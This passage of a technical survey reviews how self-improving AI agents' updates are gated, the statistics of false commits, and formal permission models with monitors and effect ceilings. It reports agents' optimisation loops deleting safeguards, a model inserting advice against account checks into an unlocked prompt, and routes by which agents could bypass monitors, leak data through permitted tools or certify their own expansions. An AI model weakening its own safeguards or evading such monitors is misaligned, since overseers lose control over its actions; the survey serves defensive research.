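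The significance test did not check safety, but it protected the agent because it rejected almost every change. It accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points in 8 percent of decisions, compared with 96 percent for the gate that accepted any higher score. This protection failed when safeguards made the work harder. In a simulated server clean-up, where the agent had only three steps per task, the four safeguards reduced DeepSeek's success from 100 to 30 percent. For the three models that could rely on it alone, the most important safeguard was asking the owner before deleting anything. The significance test accepted the removal of this safeguard in 15 of 20 proposals.

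Using more test tasks made this problem worse. When a safeguard lowered task success by 15 points, all six agents stayed safe with a significance test on 20 tasks, but none did with a test on 40. The larger test more reliably detected that agents solved more tasks without the safeguard, so the safeguard was more likely to be removed.

On the same clean-up tasks, requiring the agent to stay safe if any one safeguard failed protected every agent but lowered task success by 35 points. Locking only the rule about asking the owner lowered it by 5 points, but locking text requires someone to know which text matters. In one run with locked safety rules, the model added advice against extra account checks to an unlocked part of the prompt. Most loops deleted safeguards on purpose, so they show which deletions a gate allows but not how often an agent would propose them in ordinary use.

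Other methods check the skill itself. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SafeEvolve on agents whose learning tasks included deliberately harmful ones. In SafeEvolve, one model checks each new skill for unsafe passages, and another removes or narrows them. Verifier-as-Gatekeeper also uses a model to review skills. SafeEvolve's software then ranks skills by usefulness and risk, and retires those that later contribute to harm. Harm on later legitimate tasks fell from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, but agents still retrieved an unsafe skill in 8.7 percent of cases. This may be partly because skills enter the library even if the repair fails, with a warning in their records.

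SafeEvolve changed success on legitimate tasks by no more than 0.4 points during learning, but lowered it in later sessions because some repairs removed useful steps. A second version accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a few legitimate tasks. This version reduced harm by 16.0 points, slightly less than the original, and kept success within 1.3 points of an agent without the checks.

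A gate can also require safety and usefulness together. *SHE* (2026) reports a run in which such a gate accepted five updates, four of them by round 5 and the last in round 17. The gate rejected some candidates because they improved one measure but not the overall balance. *ETA* (2026) sets a stricter rule for agents that act in physical environments, rejecting an update for any safety regression on held-out tasks.

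A gate that allowed no increase in the unsafe rate would have rejected every skill library Zhang and colleagues tested, because skills raised that rate in all 15 of their comparisons. Rejecting the libraries would also have meant losing an average gain of 10.3 points on legitimate tasks. Testing skills one at a time might let some through, but many procedures that help with a legitimate request will also help with a harmful one.

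Zhang and colleagues instead kept the skills and had a separate program check each action before the agent could carry it out. With Qwen3-30B, this lowered the unsafe rate by 24 to 46 points and success on legitimate tasks by 3 to 8 points. The agent still did better on legitimate tasks than it had without skills or checks. On household tasks, however, it took a prohibited action in response to 44 percent of harmful requests.

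## Statistical theory of accepting changes on noisy tests

The gates in these experiments test each candidate on a few dozen tasks, so luck influences many decisions. In one of Nakajima's runs, the last two prompt additions to go live changed held-out accuracy by no more than a point. A false commit is a promoted change that doesn't improve true performance, which is the agent's average score over all the requests it might receive. No test set measures this average exactly.

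### Why a higher score is weak evidence

Suppose the hospital tests every candidate on the same 40 tasks and promotes any that solves more of them than the incumbent. A useless candidate still changes some results, because different wording leads the model to different answers. Say the two versions differ on ten tasks, and each of the ten is equally likely to favour either version. The candidate then comes out ahead with probability

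½ × (1 − 252/1024) ≈ 0.38,

where 252/1024 is the chance of an even split. This rule would promote about 38 of every 100 useless candidates.

Adding tasks doesn't fix the rule. With 160 tasks and 40 differing results, an even split is less likely, so the rule promotes 44 percent of useless candidates. A larger set makes large leads by chance rarer, but that helps only if the rule requires a minimum lead.

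Testing many candidates also makes it likely that at least one will show a large lead by chance. In the 40-task example, a useless candidate leads by eight tasks or more, an apparent gain of 20 percentage points, about once in 93 tries. If the hospital tests 100 such candidates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one leads by this much is about two in three.

### What goes wrong when tasks are reused

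The calculation above assumes that nobody looked at the tasks before writing each candidate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, study what happens when this isn't true. If the hospital lists 100 candidates in advance, a standard correction for 100 tests is enough. If each candidate depends on how earlier ones scored, the hospital can't list them in advance. After 49 pass-or-fail results, as many as 2⁴⁹ different candidates could come fiftieth, and a correction would have to cover them all.

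Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts software between the developer and the held-out tasks. The software compares a candidate's average scores on the training and held-out tasks. If the gap is below a slightly randomised threshold, the developer gets only the training score, and learns only that the two roughly agree. If the gap is larger, the developer gets the held-out score with random noise added. After B answers of this second kind, the software stops answering altogether.

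The guarantee requires held-out tasks that are independent draws from the agent's real work. To keep the answers to m queries within τ of the true values with probability 1 − β, the number of tasks has to be of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

Because m appears only inside logarithms, one set of tasks can test a very large number of candidates, as long as few of them overfit.

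Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, a method that returns only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of yeses. Suppose the hospital tests 100 candidates in turn, reveals only whether each one passed, and stops after three promotions. At most 166,751 sequences of answers are possible, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ without the limit. If a candidate must lead by ten points to pass, the paper's bound implies that about 3,900 tasks are enough to keep the chance of any false commit in the whole run below 5 percent.

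Few agents meet these conditions. The model that writes the next skill often reads full records of failed runs, which contain far more information than a yes-or-no answer. In GRASP, a task used to judge one edit can later supply the failure that prompts another.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants who submit repeatedly to a leaderboard begin to overfit the data behind it. Blum and Hardt's method shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the old one by a set margin. They report that it withstood practical attacks and remained useful on real submissions to Kaggle, a competition website. But the method needs a lot of data. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error below ε takes a number of samples roughly proportional to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts an entrant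 holds. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as many samples.

### PACE: betting on each comparison

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a rule that needs neither noise nor a budget of answers. The paper is a June preprint by one independent researcher.

Software runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores every task that both solve or both fail. It counts a win when only the candidate solves a task and a loss when only the incumbent does. The software starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half of it on a win before each result, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. It promotes the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

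If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are at most as likely as losses. The average multiplier is then at most

(1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1,

so the expected wealth never rises above 1, however long the betting continues. Let p be the chance that such a candidate ever reaches 20. If the software stops betting at that point, the expected wealth is at least 20p, because wealth can't be negative. Since 20p can't exceed 1, p is at most 1/20, or 5 percent. A developer who wants a limit of α instead sets the threshold at 1/α.

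This argument holds after any number of tasks, so the developer can check the result after each one and stop early. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this because it assumes the number of tasks is fixed in advance. A developer who keeps checking until the result looks good will get false positives more often than the test's stated error rate.

Eight straight wins are enough to promote a candidate. With one loss, it needs ten wins, because nine leave the wealth at 19.2, just below the threshold.

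| Losses | Wins needed | Wealth reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 11 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 24.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 20.5 |

This standard is demanding on 40 tasks, because a candidate has to be at least eight tasks ahead at some point, a lead of 20 percentage points. The typical edit that GRASP accepted gained about three tasks out of 36 and would almost certainly have failed. In the earlier example with ten differing results, a useless candidate passes only if it wins the first eight. The true chance of a false commit is therefore 1/256, or about 0.4 percent, well under the guaranteed limit of 5 percent.

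The rule can also miss a real improvement, however many tasks are run. Each loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63 percent of the tasks that aren't ties. A candidate with 60 wins and 40 losses is probably a real improvement, but if its wealth hasn't reached 20 along the way, it is only 0.03 after those 100 results. With smaller bets, the rule would eventually accept this candidate, but it would need more tasks to accept candidates that are clearly better.

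### What the PACE experiments found

ZayxShawn tested the rule only on changes to an agent's prompt. The agents used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. They solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed one prompt edit per round. The gate reused the same 40 tasks throughout, and 120 separate audit tasks measured whether each promoted edit had helped.

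In one set of runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing it gave a large real gain. In the other set, no large gain was available, and the model's answers varied randomly from run to run. The table compares PACE with the rule of keeping any edit that raises the score. Changes in accuracy are measured on the audit tasks, in percentage points.

| Setting and model size | Simple rule: commits per run | Of these, false | Simple rule: change in accuracy | PACE: commits per run | PACE: change in accuracy |
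|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain, 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Real gain, 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No large gain, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No large gain, 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| No large gain, 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

When a real gain was available, PACE promoted the useful edit in all ten runs and promoted nothing else. The simple rule also found the useful edit, but with the largest model its final accuracy varied widely between runs because it accepted some harmful edits. When no large gain was available, the simple rule made 13 to 21 commits per run, most of them false. PACE made one commit across three runs with each of the two smaller models, and the audit apparently counted both commits as false.

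The percentages are rough. The audit labelled a commit false if accuracy on 120 tasks did not rise, so an edit with a small real effect could easily get the wrong label. When a real gain was available, the simple rule's error rates came from only 17 commits with one model and 15 with the other. The simple rule's 13 to 21 commits per run are more reliable evidence of a problem, since PACE made almost none under the same conditions.

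The experiments give less support to the betting itself. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of tasks matched PACE when a real gain was available, and made fewer than one commit per run when there was no gain to find. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from requiring strong evidence from comparisons on the same tasks. Betting saves some work by stopping early, and PACE evaluated 18 percent fewer problems than the simple rule with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

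A gain of 57 or 74 points is also easy to detect. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. The simple rule gained the full 18, but 17 percent of its commits were false. Most edits that GRASP and SkillOpt accept produce even smaller gains.

### How far the 5 percent guarantee reaches

The limit of 5 percent applies to each candidate separately, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. A hospital that tests 100 useless candidates could expect up to five false commits. If every candidate had the full 5 percent chance and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false commit would be

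1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

The guarantee weakens further if the test tasks were used to write the candidate. Suppose the model that writes prompts has seen the 40 tasks and includes the correct potassium values for eight of the patients in the candidate. The candidate wins those eight tasks and goes live with a wealth of 25.6, though it is no better for any other patient. Betting protects against checking one candidate's results repeatedly, but not against a candidate written with knowledge of the answers. ZayxShawn offers no proof for this case and relies on the experiments, in which PACE made few false commits despite reusing the tasks.

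To limit errors over a whole run, a developer can divide a single error budget among the tests. In Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Statistical Gödel Machines*, the kth test gets an error level αₖ, fixed before its results come in, and all the levels together add up to no more than δ. Then

chance of any false commit ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

Each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, though the tests don't have to be independent of one another. The developer should therefore freeze the candidate before drawing its test tasks. The agent must also be unable to edit the test software or reset the count of tests.

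One suitable schedule is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ at 5 percent, the first test gets 2.5 percent and the tenth gets about 0.045 percent. Under PACE's betting rule, a candidate would need 10 straight wins in the first test and 19 in the tenth.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs on a numerical problem where they knew the true effect of every change. Promoting whatever scored higher on eight sampled tasks produced at least one false commit in 76.5 percent of the runs. The error budget and a separate 5 percent limit for each candidate both produced no false commits, but each needed more than eight times as many comparisons.

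In four further simulations, the error budget did reduce the share of runs with a false commit, from 3.35–3.95 percent with separate limits to 0.15–0.20 percent. But almost all the false commits it prevented would have had no effect, and final performance was lower in all four simulations. In one of them, the number of real improvements accepted per run fell from 5.36 to 5.03. A hospital would gain little from the budget unless even useless changes were a burden, for example because a clinician has to read each one.

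### Admission on fresh tasks

Wei and colleagues give an admission rule in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (October 2026) that avoids reuse altogether. In each of T rounds, the developer fixes up to K candidates, then draws m new tasks and runs the incumbent and every candidate on all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison in the run satisfies

true gain ≥ observed gain − √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m).

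The developer promotes a candidate only if the right-hand side is above zero. This covers the whole run, because the KT inside the logarithm allows for every comparison the developer might make.

The rule has several assumptions:

- The new tasks play no part in writing or choosing the candidates.
- They are independent draws from the mix of tasks in all rounds so far. Related requests from one session count as a group, and running the same task again doesn't add a task.
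- Scores lie between 0 and 1 and contain no systematic error.
- The model and the scoring method stay the same.

The bound requires many test tasks. Suppose the hospital tests four candidates in each of 25 rounds and accepts a 5 percent chance of any false commit. With 40 tasks per round, a candidate would need an observed gain of more than 62 points. To certify an observed gain just above 10 points, the hospital needs about 1,520 new tasks per round, or 38,000 over the run. For a gain of 5 points, it needs about 6,080 per round. The bound allows for the worst possible variation in scores, so a method that accounts for ties could need fewer tasks.

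The 38,000 tasks are roughly ten times what SparseValidate needed in the earlier example, but SparseValidate ended after three promotions and let the skill-writing model learn only pass or fail from the tasks. With fresh tasks, the hospital can hand over the full records after each round and use them for training, as long as it never uses those tasks again to admit a candidate.

Real requests supply new tasks, but someone still has to work out the correct answers. If a language model scores the responses instead, its errors may favour one version. Wei and colleagues therefore subtract a further 2η from the gain, where η is the largest possible gap between the measured and true average score of any version. If the scoring could be off by 3 points, a candidate's measured gain must be another 6 points higher to pass. Estimating η requires independent checks, such as having clinicians score a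 sample of answers.

A rise in the average can also hide losses on tasks the agent used to solve. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, measure these separately. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, L the contribution to the overall score from tasks it fails, and D the average size of the change on tasks it solves. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D.

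If the incumbent fails 30 percent of tasks and D is 5 points, the losses could be as large as 3.5 points, so the repairs must add more than that. GRASP's rule also weighs repairs against regressions, but it compares raw counts, while Cai and colleagues subtract an allowance for error in each estimate. The developer must also collect new reference results after every promotion, because the new incumbent fails on different tasks.

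The same allowances limit how good an agent can become under this rule. If Cai and colleagues' rule allows an average change of 5 points on solved tasks and another 5 for measurement error, it can't certify any improvement to an agent that already scores above about 90 percent. Their alternative uses evidence of each candidate's actual losses, which raises this limit.

### SEA's certificates and error budget

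*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, July 2026) combines several of these methods in SEA, an agent architecture from JPMorgan. In each round, SEA writes an audit record, called a certificate, that contains the decision, the share of the error budget spent, and the measurements behind the decision. One possible decision is "no solution found", which leaves the incumbent in place.

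SEA judges a change to the harness by running the old and new versions on the same tasks with matched random settings. It calculates a lower limit on the gain, then subtracts a correction for how far the change shifts the spread of outcomes. The change passes if the result is above a small negative tolerance.

A gate that tolerates versions slightly worse than the incumbent can let an agent decline over many updates, even if each loss is too small to notice. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical prediction software that studied this effect under the name "bio-creep".

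SEA's error budget builds on Wu and colleagues' method and needs no limit on the number of tests. The kth test may spend

δₖ = δ₀/(3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)),

and these amounts add up to the total budget δ₀. With a budget of 5 percent, the first test gets 3.1 percent, the second 0.6 percent and the tenth about 0.03 percent. Sengupta notes that using 2 in place of 3.39 would overspend the budget by 69 percent, an error that would be easy to miss because the software would run normally.

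Published proofs exist for the individual statistical tools, but Sengupta doesn't claim one for their combination. An agent that proposes its own changes may find weaknesses in the test, and each promoted change can alter the data that later tests use. Whether the error limit still holds under these conditions is an open question.

Sengupta compared SEA with an agent that had the same surrounding software but none of SEA's algorithms, using 52 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With GLM 5.2, SEA solved 28 tasks and the comparison agent solved 24. With GPT-5.5, SEA solved 34 and the comparison agent solved 29.

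Sengupta measured these gains with the statistical gate on harness changes switched off, so they don't show whether the gate works. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system. When Sengupta ran the gate alone with GPT-5.5, it accepted no changes, so the agent kept the same configuration as the comparison agent. It still solved seven more tasks (36 versus 29), which Sengupta attributes to chance. If chance can produce a difference that large, single runs can't establish that the algorithms caused gains of four and five tasks.

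### What a statistical certificate leaves out

All of these guarantees concern an average score, so they can miss rare, severe failures such as a hidden allergy. If one hospital request in 200 is about allergies, a test with 1,520 tasks would contain only about eight of them. The hospital would need about 3,000 allergy questions without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that the assistant misses fewer than one allergy in 1,000. Wu and colleagues state that their result doesn't limit catastrophic losses. Adding ordinary tasks can also make a harmful change easier to certify, as So and colleagues found when a safeguard lowered task success.

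A certificate also applies only to the mix of tasks behind it. Suppose a new skill adds 10 points on laboratory questions and loses 15 on medication questions. If 80 percent of requests concern laboratory results, the average rises by

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 points.

If the hospital then opens the assistant to pharmacists and the laboratory share falls to 30 percent, the same skill lowers the average by 7.5 points. Cai and colleagues can extend their guarantee to changing tasks only by subtracting an amount for how much the task mix has changed, which the developer has to estimate.

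Tests that guard against false commits also miss some real improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would detect a change that wins 55 percent of comparisons and loses 45 percent, given at most 512 comparisons. It would detect the change 29 percent of the time at an error level of 5 percent, but only 4.6 percent of the time at the stricter level for the tenth test in a run. At that stricter level, no test could detect the change more than 14.6 percent of the time with the same data.

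Missing improvements is especially harmful when the work keeps changing. Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, simulated an agent that sorts numbers by a rule that reverses three times in 120 steps, with 10 percent of the feedback wrong. An agent that never changed its prompt was right 48 percent of the time. Revising the prompt after each reported error raised this to 90 percent, and revising it only after errors had accumulated did as well with half as many revisions. Neither method has a statistical guarantee, and the task is far simpler than hospital work. But if the record system changed every few months, a gate that took six months to gather enough fresh tasks would leave the assistant following instructions for a system the hospital no longer used.

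## Formal models of permission for an agent that changes

Tests on fresh tasks can show that a new version of an agent works better than the old one, but not whether it may use the old one's permissions. For example, a programmer might let an agent edit one repository to find out why a test is failing. While working, the agent saves text from a tool as a standing rule and replaces its local test routine with a skill that calls an online service. The session is still open and the agent's credentials still work, but the programmer gave those credentials to an agent that had neither the rule nor the skill.

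In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (July 2026), Zhang and Zhang use the term "authorisation continuity" for the question of when permission given to one version of an agent still holds for the next. The paper offers definitions, a proof and a classification of changes, but no experiments. Other researchers have since built and tested parts of similar models.

### Why good performance isn't permission

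Zhang and Zhang distinguish between what an agent can work out (its competence), what actions its tools make possible, and what effects the surrounding system lets it produce on a user's behalf (its authority). An agent can become better at writing code, or gain a tool for releasing it, without gaining any right to release it.

A good record is also evidence only about the kind of work it covers. An agent that has fixed 200 bugs has shown that it can fix bugs, but not that it would ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or that its newest tool does only what the old one did.

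The authority that a task needs can change too. If a new test routine reports its results to a remote service, the agent needs new network access. If a local program replaces an online check, the agent needs less authority. Needs can also change while the agent's model, tools and memory stay the same. For example, an agent that has finished testing needs a new permission to push its work to the shared repository.

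A fixed set of permissions is either too small to finish the job or larger than most of the job requires. Granting whatever permissions the agent claims to need would be worse, because an attacker who alters the agent's memory or plan also alters that claim.

### The transition envelope and the effect ceiling

In Zhang and Zhang's model, a monitor outside the agent checks each action before it takes effect. The user's permission, called a grant, fixes an effect ceiling B, the set of external effects it can ever allow. The grant also fixes a starting authority within that ceiling and a transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change that leave the grant in force.

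If the agent or its circumstances have changed in a way that isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action. Otherwise it works out the active authority P:

P = P(proposed) ∩ B,

which keeps only those proposed effects that are also in the ceiling. The agent can give up authority at any time. Any other change, including a swap of one permission for another, needs the evidence that the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the user can change B.

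Suppose the programmer's ceiling covers editing the repository, running tests locally and pushing to a single branch (a separate line of work within the repository). The agent starts with permission to edit and test. The envelope lists adding new skills and moving between testing and pushing, but not changing the model. To push, the agent needs a pass from an independent server that runs its own copy of the tests.

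| Change | In the envelope? | Proposed authority | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new skill uploads test logs to an outside service | Yes | Edit, test, upload | Refuses the upload, whatever the evidence, and lets editing and testing continue |
| The agent moves from testing to pushing | Yes | Edit, test, push | Allows pushing once the server reports a pass |
| The agent returns to testing | Yes | Edit, test | Withdraws permission to push at once |
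| Another company's model replaces the current one | No | Edit, test | Suspends the grant until the programmer issues a new one |

A check on effects alone would miss the change of model, because the agent still asks only to edit and test, even though a system the programmer never evaluated is now choosing the edits. A programmer who didn't mind this could have included model changes in the envelope at the start.

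The monitor can suspend a grant only in response to changes it detects. A company that provides a model over the internet may change it without telling anyone, and Zhang and Zhang list this as an unsolved problem.

### Six classes of change

Zhang and Zhang classify the changes that a monitor should watch for by why an old grant may no longer fit.

| Class | Examples | Why the grant may not fit | Typical response |
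|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | New model, prompt, skill or stored memory | The agent chooses its actions differently | Evaluate the agent again, and continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Capability | New tool, credential or network access | The agent may be able to produce new effects | Recalculate active authority, or ask for a limited new grant |
| Delegation | New sub-agent, or a new model in an old one | An agent the user never evaluated may use the grant | Give the sub-agent only what its subtask needs |
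| Task phase | From testing to pushing, or from drafting to sending | The next action is harder to undo | Require evidence before the new phase |
| Trust context | A web page, email or tool output becomes a lasting instruction | Outside text may steer the agent | Record the source, and review before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Changed approval rule, sandbox or log | The safeguards may be weaker | Stop until someone with higher authority approves |

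Most learned components belong to the control-state class, but the classes overlap. For example, a memory copied from a web page also changes the trust context. Some systems cancel permission only when the agent's list of tools changes, so they miss new memories and prompts, new phases of a task, delegation and weakened safeguards.

The classification doesn't specify how finely to describe a change. In the hospital, the date-filter skill and a skill that searches the whole ward both count as "new skill", so an envelope that allows one also allows the other. The hospital could instead tie the grant to a digital fingerprint of every file, which would detect every change, but then correcting a spelling mistake would suspend the assistant. A label such as "new skill that passed the regression test" is a workable compromise, though the envelope is then only as reliable as that test.

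Changes that are acceptable one at a time can also add up to an unacceptable one. For example, the envelope may allow the agent to add a software library and to edit a settings file, and the two together may open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model leaves open. They guard against it by estimating, before each action, everything the agent could now bring about. No program can work this out exactly for an agent that runs arbitrary code, so the estimate has to err on the high side, and the monitor will sometimes stop harmless work.

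### The non-amplification theorem

For an action a taken in state S, let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor has verified as requested, and Eff(S, a) the effects that the action really has. The theorem holds that no change to the agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that the user has issued. The proof is one line, in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B.

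By assumption, an action's real effects lie within its request. The monitor refuses any request that exceeds the active authority, and the intersection with B keeps the active authority within the ceiling. A sub-agent's authority lies within its parent's, and a finite chain of parents leads back to a ceiling that the user issued.

The proof needs four assumptions, and a failure of any one of them breaks it.

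**The monitor must check every protected effect.** If the coding agent finds a stored password and uses it to contact the code server directly, its push bypasses the monitor, and the agent can write to any branch the password gives it access to.

A monitor that checks an agent's requests relies on the assumption that each request limits the effects that can follow. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which the agent's harness loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then asks to run the tests, which it is allowed to do, and the test output goes to an outside server. The monitor applies its rule correctly every time, yet the agent can repeat the leak without limit. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) produced a similar failure by changing what a tool did without changing its published description. The forbidden effect got past every approval rule they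 tried.

**Delegated authority has an upper limit.** A sub-agent that inherits the programmer's credentials instead of a share of the agent's authority can push to the main branch.

**The monitor lies outside the agent's control.** If the agent may edit the monitor's settings, it can add the main branch to its own ceiling.

The theorem follows almost directly from these assumptions, so in practice it is useful as a list of what engineers have to establish. The assumption about requests is probably the hardest to meet, because a tool's code can run on someone else's computer. The proof doesn't use the transition envelope, so it would hold even if the envelope allowed every change. The case for the envelope rests on what the user consented to, which the mathematics doesn't cover.

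In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur and colleagues used proof-checking software to verify that a series of safe tool updates remains safe as a whole. The proof assumed that the program had judged each update correctly, so it did not guarantee that the program itself was safe. The version of their rule submitted for review accepted 27 of 330 authority-widening updates in a benchmark. They have since fixed the rule, and it accepted none on the same benchmark.

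### Evidence that the agent can produce itself

If the coding agent could earn permission to push by passing the tests on its own machine, a malicious instruction could lead it to delete the failing tests or write new ones that always pass. A programmer working out the worst case would therefore have to assume that the agent can push from the start.

Zhang and Zhang prove in general that if an agent can use its existing authority to produce the evidence for every further expansion, the security bound is the full authority ceiling, however little authority is currently active. This evidence still helps keep an honest but unready agent from pushing broken code. Because no evidence can raise the ceiling, the theorem holds even if the rule for weighing evidence is imperfect.

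A tighter bound requires every route to the dangerous permission to depend on something the agent can't bring about. Zhang and Zhang suggest a person's countersignature, an outside attestation, a calendar condition, or an evaluation the agent can't run on itself. The server in the example qualifies only because it keeps its own copy of the tests. Tests usually sit in the same repository as the code, where this agent could edit them.

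Evidence from several evaluators may not be independent, because one party may control them all. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) traces each evaluator to whoever controls it, so approvals from several programs that the candidate agent controls count as self-certification.

Some companies and industry groups recommend giving agents more freedom as their record improves. Zhang and Zhang do not object to this below a fixed ceiling. But if good performance can remove the final limit and the agent can produce its own performance record, the system guarantees only the limits of the highest stage the agent could reach.

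Active authority also tends to rise toward the ceiling and stay there, because a passed test doesn't expire. Zhang and Zhang recommend withdrawing any permission that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces ordinary exposure but not the worst case, because the agent can regain the permission the same way it first got it.

Valid evidence can also stop applying when conditions change. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to present conditions. A trading agent's evaluation in calm markets remains a true record after a crash, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. Shajari's software then reduces the agent's authority and gives the reduced authority a new version number. If an order approved under version 41 is still queued when version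 42 takes effect, the software rejects it and requires a new decision. The prototype did this in simulated trading scenarios that Shajari wrote. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines a related problem, in which approval given in harmless conditions lets an agent act without asking again after conditions change.

An experiment in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that changed agents may be more exposed to this problem than unchanged ones. Models revised programs for two authorisation tasks over four generations, with a full set of tests at the start. The researchers then added a condition that made permission depend on an earlier grant or on a resource's classification. Of 24 programs revised by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 passed the original tests but behaved unsafely under the new condition. Every unrevised program remained correct.

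### Requests, broad ceilings and permitted harm

A monitor that keeps suspending grants will tire its users, who may then approve whatever they are shown. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this problem but don't measure it. Ameur and colleagues measured it for one kind of change, updates to tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Under their rule, approval remains valid after an update only if the tool accepts no new values for any input that could affect authority. Every input is assumed to affect authority unless someone has marked it as harmless.

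They applied several rules to 604 releases of 39 tool servers, in which 1,197 tool updates changed the accepted inputs.

| When the software asks for approval again | Requests |
|---|---|
| After any change to the accepted inputs | 1,197 |
| Only if some old requests would stop working | 617 |
| If the update could widen authority (*SchemaCaps*) | 645 |

The 617 and 645 requests are similar in number but mostly differ in content. Of the 580 updates that left every old request working, 412 widened some input, and the compatibility rule allowed all of them. One such update let an agent choose which command interpreter would run its commands, so a restriction written for the old interpreter no longer limited what the agent could do. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products and found none that asked users to approve a tool again after it was widened, though they couldn't determine this for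 two of them.

*SchemaCaps* therefore catches far more of the updates that matter for permission than the compatibility rule does, with 28 more requests. Many of its requests would still concern trivial changes. Ameur and colleagues examined the compatible updates by hand and confirmed that 76 added or widened an input that meaningfully affects authority. Every rule would also have triggered requests for 907 newly added tools.

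A broad ceiling avoids many of these requests but protects little. If B contains every possible effect, the theorem is still true but rules nothing out. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe an assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. They also cite a study in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of cases, so agents can't be relied on to leave spare authority unused.

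An agent can do serious harm even under a narrow ceiling. The coding agent is allowed to read a file of customer passwords and to push to its branch. If the public can see that branch, the agent can expose the passwords using only permitted effects. Zhang and Zhang's theorem limits each effect separately and doesn't track information passing from one to the next. It also doesn't prevent bad work, such as a permitted push that contains a security flaw.

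Parkinson and colleagues propose a ceiling on combinations. In a single session, an agent could never have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out or make changes. Giving up access to private data wouldn't reset the rule, because the agent has already read the data. Permissions would also cost more as the agent approached the forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that it has already held, the cost is multiplied by

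1/(1 − φ),

which gives 1.5 after one of the three and 3 after two. The software would refuse the third at any price. The model that plans the agent's work would see these costs and could choose a route that needs less authority.

Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and it is poorly suited to an agent that learns. A session's history ends when the software discards the agent's context and memory. An agent that saves a memory containing private data could use that memory in a new session, where the agent is again allowed to send information out.

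### Copies, successors and rollbacks

Zhang and Zhang leave open what happens when one agent becomes several. Suppose an agent may spend £100 and two improved versions replace it. If each inherits the full permission, they can spend £200 together without either exceeding its £100 limit. Zhu and Wang prevent this with a ledger, kept outside the agents, that divides the remaining authority among successors instead of copying it. The ledger activates a successor and disables its predecessor in one step, so a crash can't leave both active.

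The protocol separates restoring an agent's files from restoring its permissions. A version restored by rollback counts as new and needs a new decision, even if every file matches the old version. Rollback does not restore money already spent or grants already revoked. If a hospital restored last month's skill library, the agent would not regain access that the hospital had withdrawn since then.

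Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases, 14 in which the software should allow the change or action and 18 in which it should refuse.

| Rule | Correct decisions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lasts as long as the session | 14 | Allowed all 18 violations |
| Any change cancels permission | 18 | Refused all 14 legitimate cases |
| Revoking a delegated permission also revokes those derived from it | 23 | Missed nine violations, some involving rollback or weakened controls |
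| Each version has an envelope and a fixed ceiling | 29 | Missed copied authority and two violations involving earlier versions |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | 32 | None |

The rule with an envelope and a ceiling is a simplified form of Zhang and Zhang's model, and its three errors all involve matters they set aside. Its score is therefore mildly encouraging for cases where permission passes from one version to a single successor. The protocol's perfect score is weaker evidence, because its designers chose both the cases and the correct answers.

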